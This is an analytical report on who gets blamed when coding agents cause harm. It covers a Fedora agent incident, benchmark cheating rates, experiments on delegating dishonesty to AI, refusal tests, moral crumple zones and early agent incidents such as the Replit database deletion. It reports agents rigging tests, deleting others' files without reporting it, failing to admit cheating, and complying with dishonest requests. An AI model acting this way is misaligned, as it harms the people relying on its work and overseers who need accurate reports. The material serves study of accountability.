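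In May 2026, developers of the Linux distribution Fedora had trouble working out who was running an agent. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), an article from the Linux news site LWN, describes how a contributor's account began reassigning bug reports and closing them with plausible but unhelpful comments. Related accounts sent code to several projects. One patch, for Fedora's installer, had little to do with the bug it was supposed to fix. When a maintainer objected, the agent kept defending the patch until he gave in and merged it. The faulty code went out in a release on May 26, and the developers removed it a week later, according to grith's *The Real Risk Isn't Rogue AI. It's Plausible AI*.

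Adam Williamson of Fedora's testing team wrote to the contributor and received a reply saying that someone had stolen the contributor's login details and that the AI system was not his. The contributor's genuine activity went back to at least 2016, but Williamson noticed that the GitHub account now presented as the contributor's was an hour old and that the recent emails did not read like his earlier ones. Williamson saw three possibilities: the contributor was telling the truth, he had been running the agent all along, or an attacker still controlled his email and was writing the replies. Williamson said he could not tell which was right, and that nothing he had found looked outright malicious.

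GitHub had meanwhile disabled the agent's account, which made its actions there hard to reconstruct. An employer could usually investigate more easily than Fedora's volunteers, because it can check an employee's computer and login records and talk to her in person. But if it keeps no record of which actions came from an agent, it could be left with much the same three possibilities.

### How often agents cheat

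An employee's claim that an agent misbehaved unprompted is more believable for some agents than for others. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests that includes a measure of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the cheating test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

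InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. An employee who blames the AI for a harmful change is therefore far easier to believe if they were using the worst of these models than if they were using the best.

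How researchers set up a test also affects the result. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* gave four models a sorting task under different kinds of pressure. When the task was impossible, agents often rigged the tests to pass, even when the instructions forbade it. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, every model tried to cheat at least sometimes. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Those tasks require the model to hack something, so models are more likely to overstep the limits than in everyday programming.

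AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* gives employers good reason not to rely on an agent's own account of what happened. When asked, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. The assistant that exposed the passwords did confess, but an investigator would still need the logs to confirm its account.

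However, cheating rates are weak evidence of how often agents commit theft or sabotage. In these tests, agents mostly took shortcuts to finish a task. A deleted test or a disabled check fits that pattern, so "the agent did it" is a reasonable first guess. Sending customers' money to one particular wallet doesn't help an agent finish a task, so an employee who blamed the agent would need a different explanation, such as poisoned training data or an outsider's instructions. Investigators need to know how often agents cause the specific kind of harm, and nobody has measured that for most kinds.

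### Deniable changes before coding agents

In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used fake identities to send patches to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each test patch appeared to fix a small bug but would have introduced a more serious one. The researchers wanted to know whether reviewers would notice. They relied on the fact that a bad patch looks the same whether its author is malicious or mistaken.

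The following April, a doctoral student from the same university sent the kernel developers some faulty patches and explained that they came from a new tool that searched code for bugs. This was an early form of the claim that "the model wrote it". Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior kernel developers, didn't believe him and banned contributions from the entire university. The researchers said that these patches had nothing to do with the earlier experiment. Kernel developers reviewed hundreds of the university's past contributions and found that the great majority were sound. The student may well have been telling the truth, but his colleagues had already lost the developers' trust.

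In a real attack, someone using the name Jia Tan put a backdoor in XZ Utils, a data compression tool that most Linux systems include. Jia Tan began sending in useful changes in 2021, became a maintainer, and released the versions with the backdoor in early 2024. One of Jia Tan's changes switched off a security feature with a stray full stop, which on its own would have passed for a typing error. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor after he noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long.

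The XZ attack took about two and a half years of human effort, and grith, which sells security software for coding agents, contrasts this with the days it took the agent in Fedora to win maintainers' trust. The suspicious activity in Fedora actually began on April 7, about seven weeks before anyone raised the alarm, but that is still far less time than the XZ attack took. Martin Kolman, who works on Fedora's installer, said the preparation for an attack like the one on XZ could look very similar to what his team had just seen.

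Nobody has publicly identified the person behind the name Jia Tan, who never had to explain the stray full stop that disabled a sandbox in XZ Utils. An employee can't disappear like that, because her employer knows who she is and can ask her about every line. She needs an explanation that will stand up to questions, and if she used a coding agent, she has several to choose from.

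## Are people more willing to do wrong through a machine?

An excuse does the most damage if it tempts someone who would otherwise have behaved well. Researchers can't run experiments with real sabotage, but they have tested whether people cheat more for small sums of money when a machine does the cheating for them. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments of this kind.

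### Cheating at dice

Most of the experiments used the die-roll task, a standard test of honesty. A participant watches a die roll on a screen, reports the number and earns one US cent per point reported, so they can earn more by lying. Every participant saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported only sixes earned 60.

In Study 1, the researchers randomly split 597 people into four groups. People in one group reported the rolls themselves. The other three groups had to have a simple program report them, and each group instructed it in a different way.

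| Group | How participants gave instructions | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | They gave none, and reported each roll themselves | About 95% |
| Rules | They stated which number the program should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training data | They chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from: honest, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
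| Goal | They set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Study 2, with 801 people, gave almost the same percentages, although participants in the three machine groups could now choose to report the rolls themselves. About half did, and the percentages for those groups cover only the participants who used the program.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the discomfort people feel when cheating makes them look dishonest to themselves or to others. Someone who tells a program to report a six whenever the die shows a one has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the program to work out the rest. The researchers say that the vaguer methods offer more "plausible deniability". Nobody was going to question the participants, so the vagueness mostly helped them deny the lie to themselves. An employee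 under investigation also has to convince someone else, and a vague instruction might help her do both.

This explanation doesn't fit the rules group well. Those rules were explicit, so vagueness can't account for the drop from 95% to 75%. The drop surprised the researchers, who had expected writing a dishonest rule to feel about as bad as lying in person. Handing the job to a program seems in itself to have made lying easier. The researchers also asked participants about guilt and similar feelings afterwards and found no clear pattern, so the evidence for moral cost is indirect.

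The effect behind the 15% figure looks real, though its exact size probably depends partly on the design of the dial. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time. But they evidently didn't set it at random. Between a third and a half of the cheaters in that group set the dial to maximum profit, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, and chance would have put only a sixth of them there. The main results also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories.

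### Asking in plain words

Employees mostly instruct coding agents in ordinary language, so Study 3 is closer to their situation. Its 390 participants wrote instructions for a human agent and for a chatbot, and also did the die-roll task themselves. By their own account of what they wanted, participants asked for some cheating in about 25% of the instructions. That is about the same as in the rules group and far lower than in the training-data and goal groups.

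People writing instructions did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. The difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance, and human raters who read the instructions without knowing whether they were meant for a person or a machine saw no difference.

However, the raters read 40% of the instructions as requests to cheat, while the writers said 25% were. Perhaps some writers understated what they had wanted, or perhaps the raters saw dishonesty in clumsy wording. Either way, the raters and writers disagreed about what short instructions for a very simple task meant, even though the raters had the full text. An investigator should expect an employee's instructions to a coding agent to be at least as hard to interpret.

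Study 4 replaced the dice with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then wrote instructions telling human and machine agents how much of it to declare. A 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross. On average, the 695 people in the final sample wanted their human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and their machine agents to declare 82.9%. The difference is tiny, though unlikely to be due to chance.

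The experiments support the claim that people will ask a machine to cheat when they wouldn't cheat in person. They give little support to the claim that people would sooner ask a machine than another human. The first claim is relevant to a programmer who used to write her own code and now delegates it to an agent. A manager who has always told programmers what to build was already delegating, so the second claim is the relevant one.

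People can also delegate dishonesty without asking for it. In another experiment, participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported past rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and they were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. Gray Swan found that coding agents differ widely in how often they cheat, so an employee who is free to choose her own could pick one known for cheating and give it instructions that contain nothing suspicious.

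### What the agents agreed to do

The researchers then recruited 975 people to carry out the die-roll instructions from Study 3 and paid them extra for doing what the writer wanted. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that, despite the extra pay, people complied with only 42% of the requests for full cheating, while GPT-4 complied with 93%. In the tax game, people complied with 26% and GPT-4 with 61%.

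When told to declare no income in the tax game, human and machine agents declared all of it equally often, in 35% of cases. People were much more likely than machines to compromise by declaring part of it (39% compared with 4%). These results complicate the idea that people refuse such instructions while machines obey them.

Köbis and colleagues also tried to stop GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 from cheating. When given no warning, Llama complied with 79% of the requests for full cheating at dice and the other three with 98%. The warnings were a general reminder that dishonesty is wrong, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat ban on misreporting. The researchers put each warning either in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's message.

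The flat ban at the end of the user's message worked best. With any of the other warnings, the three newer models still usually cheated at dice. GPT-4, the oldest, responded well to all the warnings. The researchers acknowledge that a person who wants to cheat won't add a ban to their own request. An employer's software could add one automatically, but it would have to name the forbidden act, which is easy for a die roll and much harder for all the ways code can do harm.

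### How often coding agents refuse

Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and overstating a die roll is a much milder request than writing malware. But 11 coding models from the same period also refused only 28.71% of the 473 requests for malicious code in *RMCBench*, a 2024 test, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026). They refused 40.36% of requests that described the code in words, but just 11.52% of those that supplied code to work from. Employees usually work on existing code, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how those models would have behaved at work.

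Newer agents refuse far more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test of Claude Code with 61 requests that break the company's rules, such as creating malware or building software to monitor people without their consent. Anthropic made each request ten times. Claude Opus 5 refused 83.6% of the time, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3%, and Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 each refused 90.7%. All four helped with at least 96.9% of a matching set of legitimate requests, so they weren't simply refusing anything to do with security. Anthropic ran the test without the extra safeguards it may apply in its products, so agents in real use may block more.

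A model that refuses 90% of requests on average may give in to the same few every time or to many occasionally. Results also vary with the test. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious coding requests in one evaluation but did worse in Claude Code, according to *Anthropic’s new model is its latest frontier in the AI agent battle*. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

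Comparing figures from different tests is even riskier. Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, point out that many tests mix requests for working malicious software with requests for an explanation of how it works. They sorted 6,675 prompts from eight collections and found 4,748 of the first kind and 1,923 of the second. So although the rise from 28.71% to about 90% probably reflects real progress, it is not a reliable measure of how much.

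One of the eight collections contains 1,377 ordinary-looking developer requests that don't mention harm but lead models to put links to scam sites in the code. These prompts are evidence that an employee who says "the model wrote it" could be telling the truth.

Refusal tests are a poor guide to insider sabotage, mainly because they use requests that would be wrong whoever made them. An agent that refuses 90% of requests for malware won't necessarily stop 90% of saboteurs, since most of the insiders in Keeney and colleagues' study used ordinary commands. Deleting a database may be routine or very damaging, depending on who still needs it and whether the person has permission, and an agent often can't check either. Anthropic notes that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Employees can make such claims convincingly because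 theirs are usually true.

### Goals and rules in code

An instruction to a coding agent resembles a rule when it specifies what the code must do, as in "never refund the same order twice". It resembles a goal when it names a result and leaves the method to the agent, as in "make the tests pass" or "cut the storage bill by a third". Telling an agent to imitate an older part of the codebase is a little like choosing its training data. Most real requests combine these. The employee with the refund problem might state exactly how refunds should work and let the agent decide everything else, including which files to change.

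This makes it hard to say which experiment applies. Coding instructions use ordinary language, like those in Study 3, where about a quarter asked for cheating. But reporting ten die rolls involves almost no choices, while even a small programming task involves dozens, so a coding instruction can leave much more unsaid. An employee's requests might be closer to the goal dial than Study 3 suggests, but neither experiment can show whether they are.

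The dial led to cheating because inflating the reports was the only way to earn more. Something similar happens in programming when a shortcut, such as deleting failing tests, helps meet the stated goal. An employee who suspects that her agent will do this and deliberately doesn't check is acting much like the participants who turned the dial towards profit and let the program inflate their reports. She is cutting corners in a way that harms her employer, but few people would call it sabotage.

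A saboteur usually wants something more specific. To get his kill switch from an agent, Davis Lu would have had to describe it in something close to an explicit rule. Such a request gives the agent the best grounds to refuse, and a session transcript may preserve it. In Studies 1 and 2, participants were also less likely to cheat when they wrote explicit rules than when they used either of the other two machine methods.

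The Beijing engineer who deleted his employer's data is a different case, because he could have asked an agent just to free up storage, the same task that went wrong in Gray Swan's test. Delegating a goal is therefore most useful to someone who wants a benefit and doesn't care who is harmed, and much less useful to someone whose aim is to do harm.

### From a few cents to sabotage

Participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying about the dice. They had no grievance against the researchers, no colleague suffered, and nobody risked losing their job or being prosecuted. In the tax game a charity lost money, which is closer to real harm, but the sums were still small.

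The die-roll task predicts some misconduct outside the laboratory. Köbis and colleagues cite studies linking it to fare-dodging, misbehaviour at school and deceptive selling. These are mostly petty offences that people commit for their own benefit. Revenge, the main recorded motive for insider sabotage, may work differently. An employee who thinks her employer deserves to suffer may feel little guilt about causing harm, so acting through a machine could not reduce her guilt much. The experiments probably apply better to opportunists, such as the man who broke his company's test servers to hide his missed deadlines.

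Larger stakes could make people more or less willing to cheat, because they make cheating more tempting but also more shameful and more dangerous. The biggest gap in the evidence is that no participant faced punishment, which is mainly what an employee with a good excuse hopes to escape. The experiments tested how delegation affects people's consciences, not whether someone who fears prison would take the risk because she could blame an AI.

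Delegation could increase wrongdoing even if it made no individual more dishonest. Köbis and colleagues argue that more delegation will mean more dishonest requests in total, and that machines will carry out more of them than people would. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) raises a related concern using a mathematical model in which people's moral preferences don't change from one interaction to the next. AI changes what people can do and what they gain from doing it, so some kinds of people prosper and become more common. In the model, a technology that increases cooperation at first can eventually make cooperative people rarer. This result is theoretical, and there is no evidence yet that it happens in workplaces.

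Köbis and colleagues suggest letting people do the work themselves as one remedy. After trying both delegation and doing the task themselves, 74% of participants in Studies 3 and 4 said they would rather do such a task themselves next time, and this preference was strongest among the honest participants. Programmers at a company where agents write nine-tenths of the code may no longer have that choice.

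A person who expects to avoid blame by acting through a machine may also misjudge how others will react. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that people considered an unfair division of money less acceptable when a machine made it on someone's behalf than when a person made it. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants judging cases that had ended badly held a person more responsible when teamed with an AI than with another human.

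## Why might an employee be blamed for what the AI did?

If people hold someone more responsible for a bad result when her teammate is an AI, a programmer may get more than her share of the blame for an agent's mistake. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, described this kind of danger before coding agents existed. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who gets blamed for an automated system they barely controlled, which shields the technology from blame.

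### Elish's argument

Automation spreads control over a system among its designers, managers, regulators, software and operators, but responsibility tends to stay with the operator. US aviation rules, for example, make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, although software controls it for most of a typical flight.

After an accident, the operator's mistake is usually the easiest part to see and to fit into a headline. The designers and managers made their decisions months or years earlier, somewhere else. If people blame the operator, they can go on believing that the machine works properly. Elish thinks this can happen intentionally or unintentionally.

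She studies how the public assigns blame, mainly in the United States, rather than who is legally liable. She relies on a handful of famous accidents, so she explains how the pattern arises but can't show how common it is.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe when they accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained out through it. A backup supply was useless because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no light or gauge in the control room showed this.

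The operators could switch pumps on and off, but they had no gauge that directly measured the cooling water level. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining backup pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted.

Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

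Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she points out that the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. They had also told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. These decisions and the design of the control room were human errors too, but in such accounts "human error" usually means the operator's mistakes.

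### Air France Flight 447

Thirty years later, on June 1, 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France plane flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down. The plane hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

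In theory, the pilots could have saved the plane. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers in highly automated aircraft, where they mainly watched the software fly. Their control sticks weren't linked, so neither could feel that the other was pushing the opposite way. At the steepest angles, the computer rejected its own readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

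French investigators described a combination of causes, including the sensors, the cockpit's feedback and the crew's training, while American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on this model, but this plane still had the old ones.

In 2023 a French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. It found some errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On May 21, 2026, an appeals court convicted both companies and called them "solely and entirely responsible", as Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) reports. It fined each company €225,000, the maximum. The aviation magazine Airways reports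 that the court cited inadequate pilot training and the known risk of icing.

Both companies, which had blamed pilot error, plan to appeal to France's highest court. If the verdict stands, the pilots will bear none of the responsibility. Elish doesn't go that far. The case also shows that blame can move from the operator to the companies, but here that took almost 17 years, and the pilots were dead. An employee who loses her job over a faulty change needs a fair judgment much sooner.

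### The Uber crash

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road with her bicycle. Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver, was there to watch the road and to brake or steer if the software failed. Uber, not Vasquez, had made the decisions that left her as the only safeguard. It had put her in the car without a second employee, and its software disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking.

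The car's self-driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to determine what she was or that she was moving into the car's path, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Days after the crash, before federal investigators had reported on the software, Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that she might seek charges against the driver.

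Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reports that they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020 and that she pleaded not guilty. The charge carried at least a year in prison, according to Scripps News. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

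The case against her was stronger than the one against the operators at Three Mile Island. Authorities said she was streaming a television show and looking down. Her lawyers replied that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone. Federal investigators concluded that her failure to watch the road was the main cause. They also cited Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers.

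Elish replies that people are bad at this kind of job. Pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases, and people do poorly when they suddenly have to step in for a machine in an emergency. Google's self-driving car project decided that it couldn't reasonably solve this problem and changed its approach. Uber gave Vasquez a task that people do badly and switched off a system that could have served as a backup. She and Uber could both deserve blame, but only she faced a criminal charge.

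As the crumple zone, she faced the criminal charges, but prosecuting her did not fully protect the technology or Uber's business. Uber withdrew its self-driving cars from Arizona, and the state's governor barred it from further testing there.

### When the operator escapes blame

Elish also describes a case in which lawsuits and press reports blamed a machine and its manufacturer, even though a technician had typed the commands. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. If a technician quickly typed a certain wrong sequence of commands, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error suggesting that it had not, so the technician gave the dose again.

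Elish suggests two reasons. The technicians could tell that something was wrong only when patients reported pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after inquiries had traced the fault to the software. The operator is more likely to be blamed when an accident becomes public immediately and the operator seems to have had a chance to stop it.

When a programmer's change brings down a popular service, customers notice within minutes, and the project's history shows her name next to the faulty code long before anyone has worked out how it got there.

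### A developer who must approve an agent's code

The employee who asked an agent to repair her company's refund system controls what she asks for, how carefully she reads the result and whether she submits it. She does not control how the AI company trained the model. She may also have no say in which agent her employer bought, how many changes she must finish in a week or how much of the codebase the agent can edit.

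Companies that report how much of their code AI writes often add, as Google did, that engineers review it. If a harmful change gets through, this assurance directs blame to the engineer who reviewed it. Pilots can be blamed in a similar way when they use an autopilot. Elish explains that, by certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when the handover goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed. The reviewer is in much the same position when a coding agent is "safe with human review".

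Elish doesn't say how much control someone needs before it is fair to blame them. But the different things that people in her cases lacked suggest judging a developer by whether she could understand the change, had time to check it, and could refuse it.

The operators at Three Mile Island lacked understanding, and a developer checking an agent's work may lack it too. She may be an expert on refunds but know little about the login code that the agent also edited. A flaw may also exist only in how two components interact, like the one that AI review tools missed in the Coldcard bitcoin devices. The developer can ask the agent to explain its work, which often helps, but then she is relying on the system she is supposed to be checking.

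Suppose a developer can review 400 lines of code an hour and an agent gives her 4,000 lines. She would need 10 hours to review them all. If she has only two, she can read 800 lines, or a fifth of the change. If one line is harmful and is equally likely to be anywhere in the change, there is an 80% chance that she never reads it, and she may not recognise it as harmful even if she does.

Checking code takes more time as output grows. If an engineer once needed half an hour to check a day's code, eight times as much code would take her four hours. At 45 times as much, roughly the growth at Anthropic since 2024, she would need 22.5 hours a day. The half hour is an invented figure, and real review speeds vary a great deal with the code. But as output grows, companies will have to let AI systems do part of the review, as Anthropic does, or accept that people approve code they haven't read.

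The third condition, refusal, depends on what happens to a developer who says no. Formally, she can nearly always reject a change, but her manager may require her to use an agent and set a target that she can meet only by skimming the code. The workers who tested the valves at Three Mile Island were also following instructions that cut corners. An investigator could check the targets and what happened to colleagues who missed them.

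All three conditions are matters of degree. A developer has little excuse for missing an obvious flaw if she had an afternoon to read 40 lines, knew the surrounding code well and was free to reject the change. If she had two hours for 4,000 lines of unfamiliar code, and her manager had insisted on a release that day, most of the blame belongs to the manager, though she should still have warned him that she hadn't read it all. If she did warn him and he told her to go ahead, she seems to have done nothing wrong.

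### Is a developer really like a pilot?

An obvious objection to the comparison with Flight 447 is that the crew had only minutes, while a developer can usually stop, run more tests, ask for a smaller change or throw the work away. Many developers also choose their own tools and decide how much freedom to give them.

This is a good reason to hold developers to a higher standard than pilots in an emergency. But it assumes that the developer made these choices herself, and her employer may have made them for her. The right to reject a change is also less useful than it seems, because to reject one for a good reason she has to find the flaw, and she didn't have time to read the code closely enough to do that. She could reject everything she hadn't read, but where agents write most of the code, that might mean rejecting most of her team's work.

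Another objection is that developers who don't expect blame will stop reading the code. This is partly true, because the person who submits a change is often the last one who could easily stop it. But blame can make her more careful only if more care is possible, and threatening her with dismissal won't help her read 4,000 lines in two hours. The threat might persuade her to refuse the work, which would be useful if her employer listened, or to keep quiet about how little she had read, which would make the next failure harder to prevent.

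### The responsibility gap

Elish worries that the wrong person will be blamed, but Andreas Matthias had earlier worried that nobody could fairly be blamed. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), he wrote that learning machines undermine the traditional rule that a machine's manufacturer or operator is responsible for what it does. If neither can predict the machine's behavior even in principle, he argued, neither can be morally responsible or liable for it. Society must then either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap".

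If nobody clearly deserves the blame but people still want someone to answer for the harm, they may settle on the nearest operator. Elish describes operators as absorbing responsibility when such gaps in responsibility arise. But her cases aren't pure examples of a gap, because managers and designers had made specific decisions that contributed to the accidents. Someone who sees only a gap would excuse the managers as well as the operators.

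*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's idea to AI agents because users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does. That is true, but few people have complete control over anything they are responsible for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises Matthias as arguing that the less people can control a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. This version suits coding agents better, because an employer can't predict which line an agent will get wrong but can predict that some will be wrong and decide how much time to allow for checking.

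Philosophers disagree about how serious the gap is. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a range from "fatalists", who think it is impossible to close, to "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope. Whether those institutions can cope depends on what people want from them. Strict liability, a legal rule that makes a producer pay for harm without proof of negligence, can compensate a victim even if nobody was at fault. But it doesn't help an employer decide whether a particular programmer deserves to lose her job.

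### How people divide the blame

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes five studies of how people in the UK and the US assign blame when an AI is involved. In each study, participants read a short story in which a person and an AI both played a part in hacking bank accounts. They then rated how much each was to blame on separate scales from 0 to 100, so the two scores didn't have to add up to 100.

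In one study, about 160 people each read one of three versions of the story, which differed in how much the user had asked for.

| What the user decided | Average blame for the user | Average blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| To make money, and to do it by hacking banks | 87 | 47 |
| Only to make money; the AI chose to hack banks | 50 | 74 |
| Neither; the AI chose both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

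Participants assigned 37 points less blame to a user who gave the AI an innocent goal than to one who asked for the crime. That difference favors an honest employee whose agent chose a harmful method by itself. It is also a rough estimate of how much blame a saboteur could avoid by convincing people that she had asked only for a result. But participants still gave a blame score of 49 to the user who had chosen neither the goal nor the method.

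The researchers also reversed the roles. When an AI told a person to make money by hacking banks and the person did it, participants gave the person a score of about 87 and the AI about 57. An AI that carried out the same order from a person had scored only 47. People evidently expect a human to refuse such an order. They might be more forgiving of an employee who accepted an agent's bad advice about code, because it is much harder to recognise bad code than to see that hacking banks is wrong.

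How much participants blamed the user also depended on who else was in the story. In another study, Carro and Lagnado added the company that had built the AI. In the version where the user gave the AI only an innocent goal, the company had skipped its security tests, and in the version where she asked for the hacking, it had found in testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway. Participants judged the user less severely than when the story left out the company, especially if she had given only an innocent goal, but their view of the AI hardly changed. An employer who looks only at the employee could therefore judge her more harshly than one who also considers her manager and the agent's maker.

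Blame even depended on how the researchers described the AI. When they presented it as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, blame for the user with the innocent goal fell from 50 to 28, although she had done exactly the same thing. A detailed technical account of an agent might help an honest employee, but it could also win a saboteur undeserved sympathy.

In these studies, participants could blame the AI without anyone being penalised. An employer can't fire or fine a model, so any penalty has to fall on someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested that situation in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* by asking 199 Americans to act as jurors, each judging two of four cases. In one, a restaurant owner asked an AI to fix his slow website. To free up space on the server, the AI deleted old data without asking. Most of it belonged to his neighbour, who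 ran an electronics store and lost $100,000 as a result.

The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI's maker and the AI. Of the 190 whose answers the researchers used for this question, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told them that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. One juror first gave the victim 10%, the user 35%, the maker 40% and the AI 15%, then changed this to 25% for the victim, 45% for the user and 30% for the maker.

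How common such shifts were depends on what counts as one. If the maker should take over all of the AI's share, some of the blame went to the wrong party in 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI. Nguyen and colleagues also used a standard in which each remaining party's share grows in proportion, which is more neutral because it doesn't require the maker to answer for everything its product does. By that standard, the victim or the user took on extra blame in 27% of the judgments, and the user did in 16 of 95 (about 17%).

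When people could no longer blame the machine, most did not blame the user more, but a substantial minority blamed the user or the victim more. The user in these cases was a private individual with no employer. At work, a manager could also take some of the blame, but the manager may be the one running the investigation.

Results from other experiments are mixed. Nguyen and colleagues cite one in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both had made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. The details of the story seem to matter at least as much as any general attitude to machines. None of these studies tested professionals investigating a real incident.

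### Two ways to get blame wrong

Any rule for assigning blame can lead to punishing an employee who meant no harm and took reasonable care, or to clearing one who did the damage on purpose. Without better evidence, making one of these errors less likely usually makes the other more likely.

The strictest rule holds whoever submits a change responsible for everything in it. The Linux kernel project is among those that make a human responsible for AI-assisted code. Under the strictest rule, a saboteur can't escape blame by saying that the model wrote the harmful line, but an honest colleague who had two hours to check 4,000 lines is also held responsible. The most lenient rule accepts "the AI did it" as an excuse whenever an agent was involved. This protects the colleague but also clears the saboteur, and it would excuse almost everyone at a company where agents write nearly all the code.

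Suppose a company traces 100 harmful changes to agent-written code, each submitted by a different employee, and two of them were sabotage. If it dismisses everyone involved, it removes both saboteurs and 98 people who meant no harm, though some of them were careless. If it accepts every claim that the agent was at fault, it keeps all 100. The company can't tell which is worse from these numbers alone, because one saboteur with access to a payment system could do more damage than all the honest mistakes combined.

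A milder penalty doesn't solve the problem. Reprimanding everyone would make the strict rule bearable for honest staff, but a saboteur would also get only a reprimand. The company can reasonably expect every submitter to help repair the damage, whatever caused it. But to decide on punishment, it needs to know what the submitter intended and how much they could control, and neither rule takes these into account.

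## Who was blamed when coding agents caused damage?

Five widely reported incidents from July 2025 to October 2026 show whom people blamed when an agent destroyed data or seemed to. None involved an accusation of sabotage, but people argued about who had instructed the agent and who had let it access the data. An employee accused of sabotage would face the same questions.

| Incident | What the agent reportedly did | Who instructed it | Who had granted the access | Who got the blame first | What emerged later |
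|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted a live database | Jason Lemkin, a startup founder | Replit, which did not keep test data apart from live data | The agent and Replit | Replit's chief executive accepted fault, and Lemkin got the data back |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Deleted and recreated a working system | Amazon engineers | Amazon, through an engineer's unexpectedly broad permissions | The agent, and the engineers who let it act alone | Still disputed; Amazon blames "user error" |
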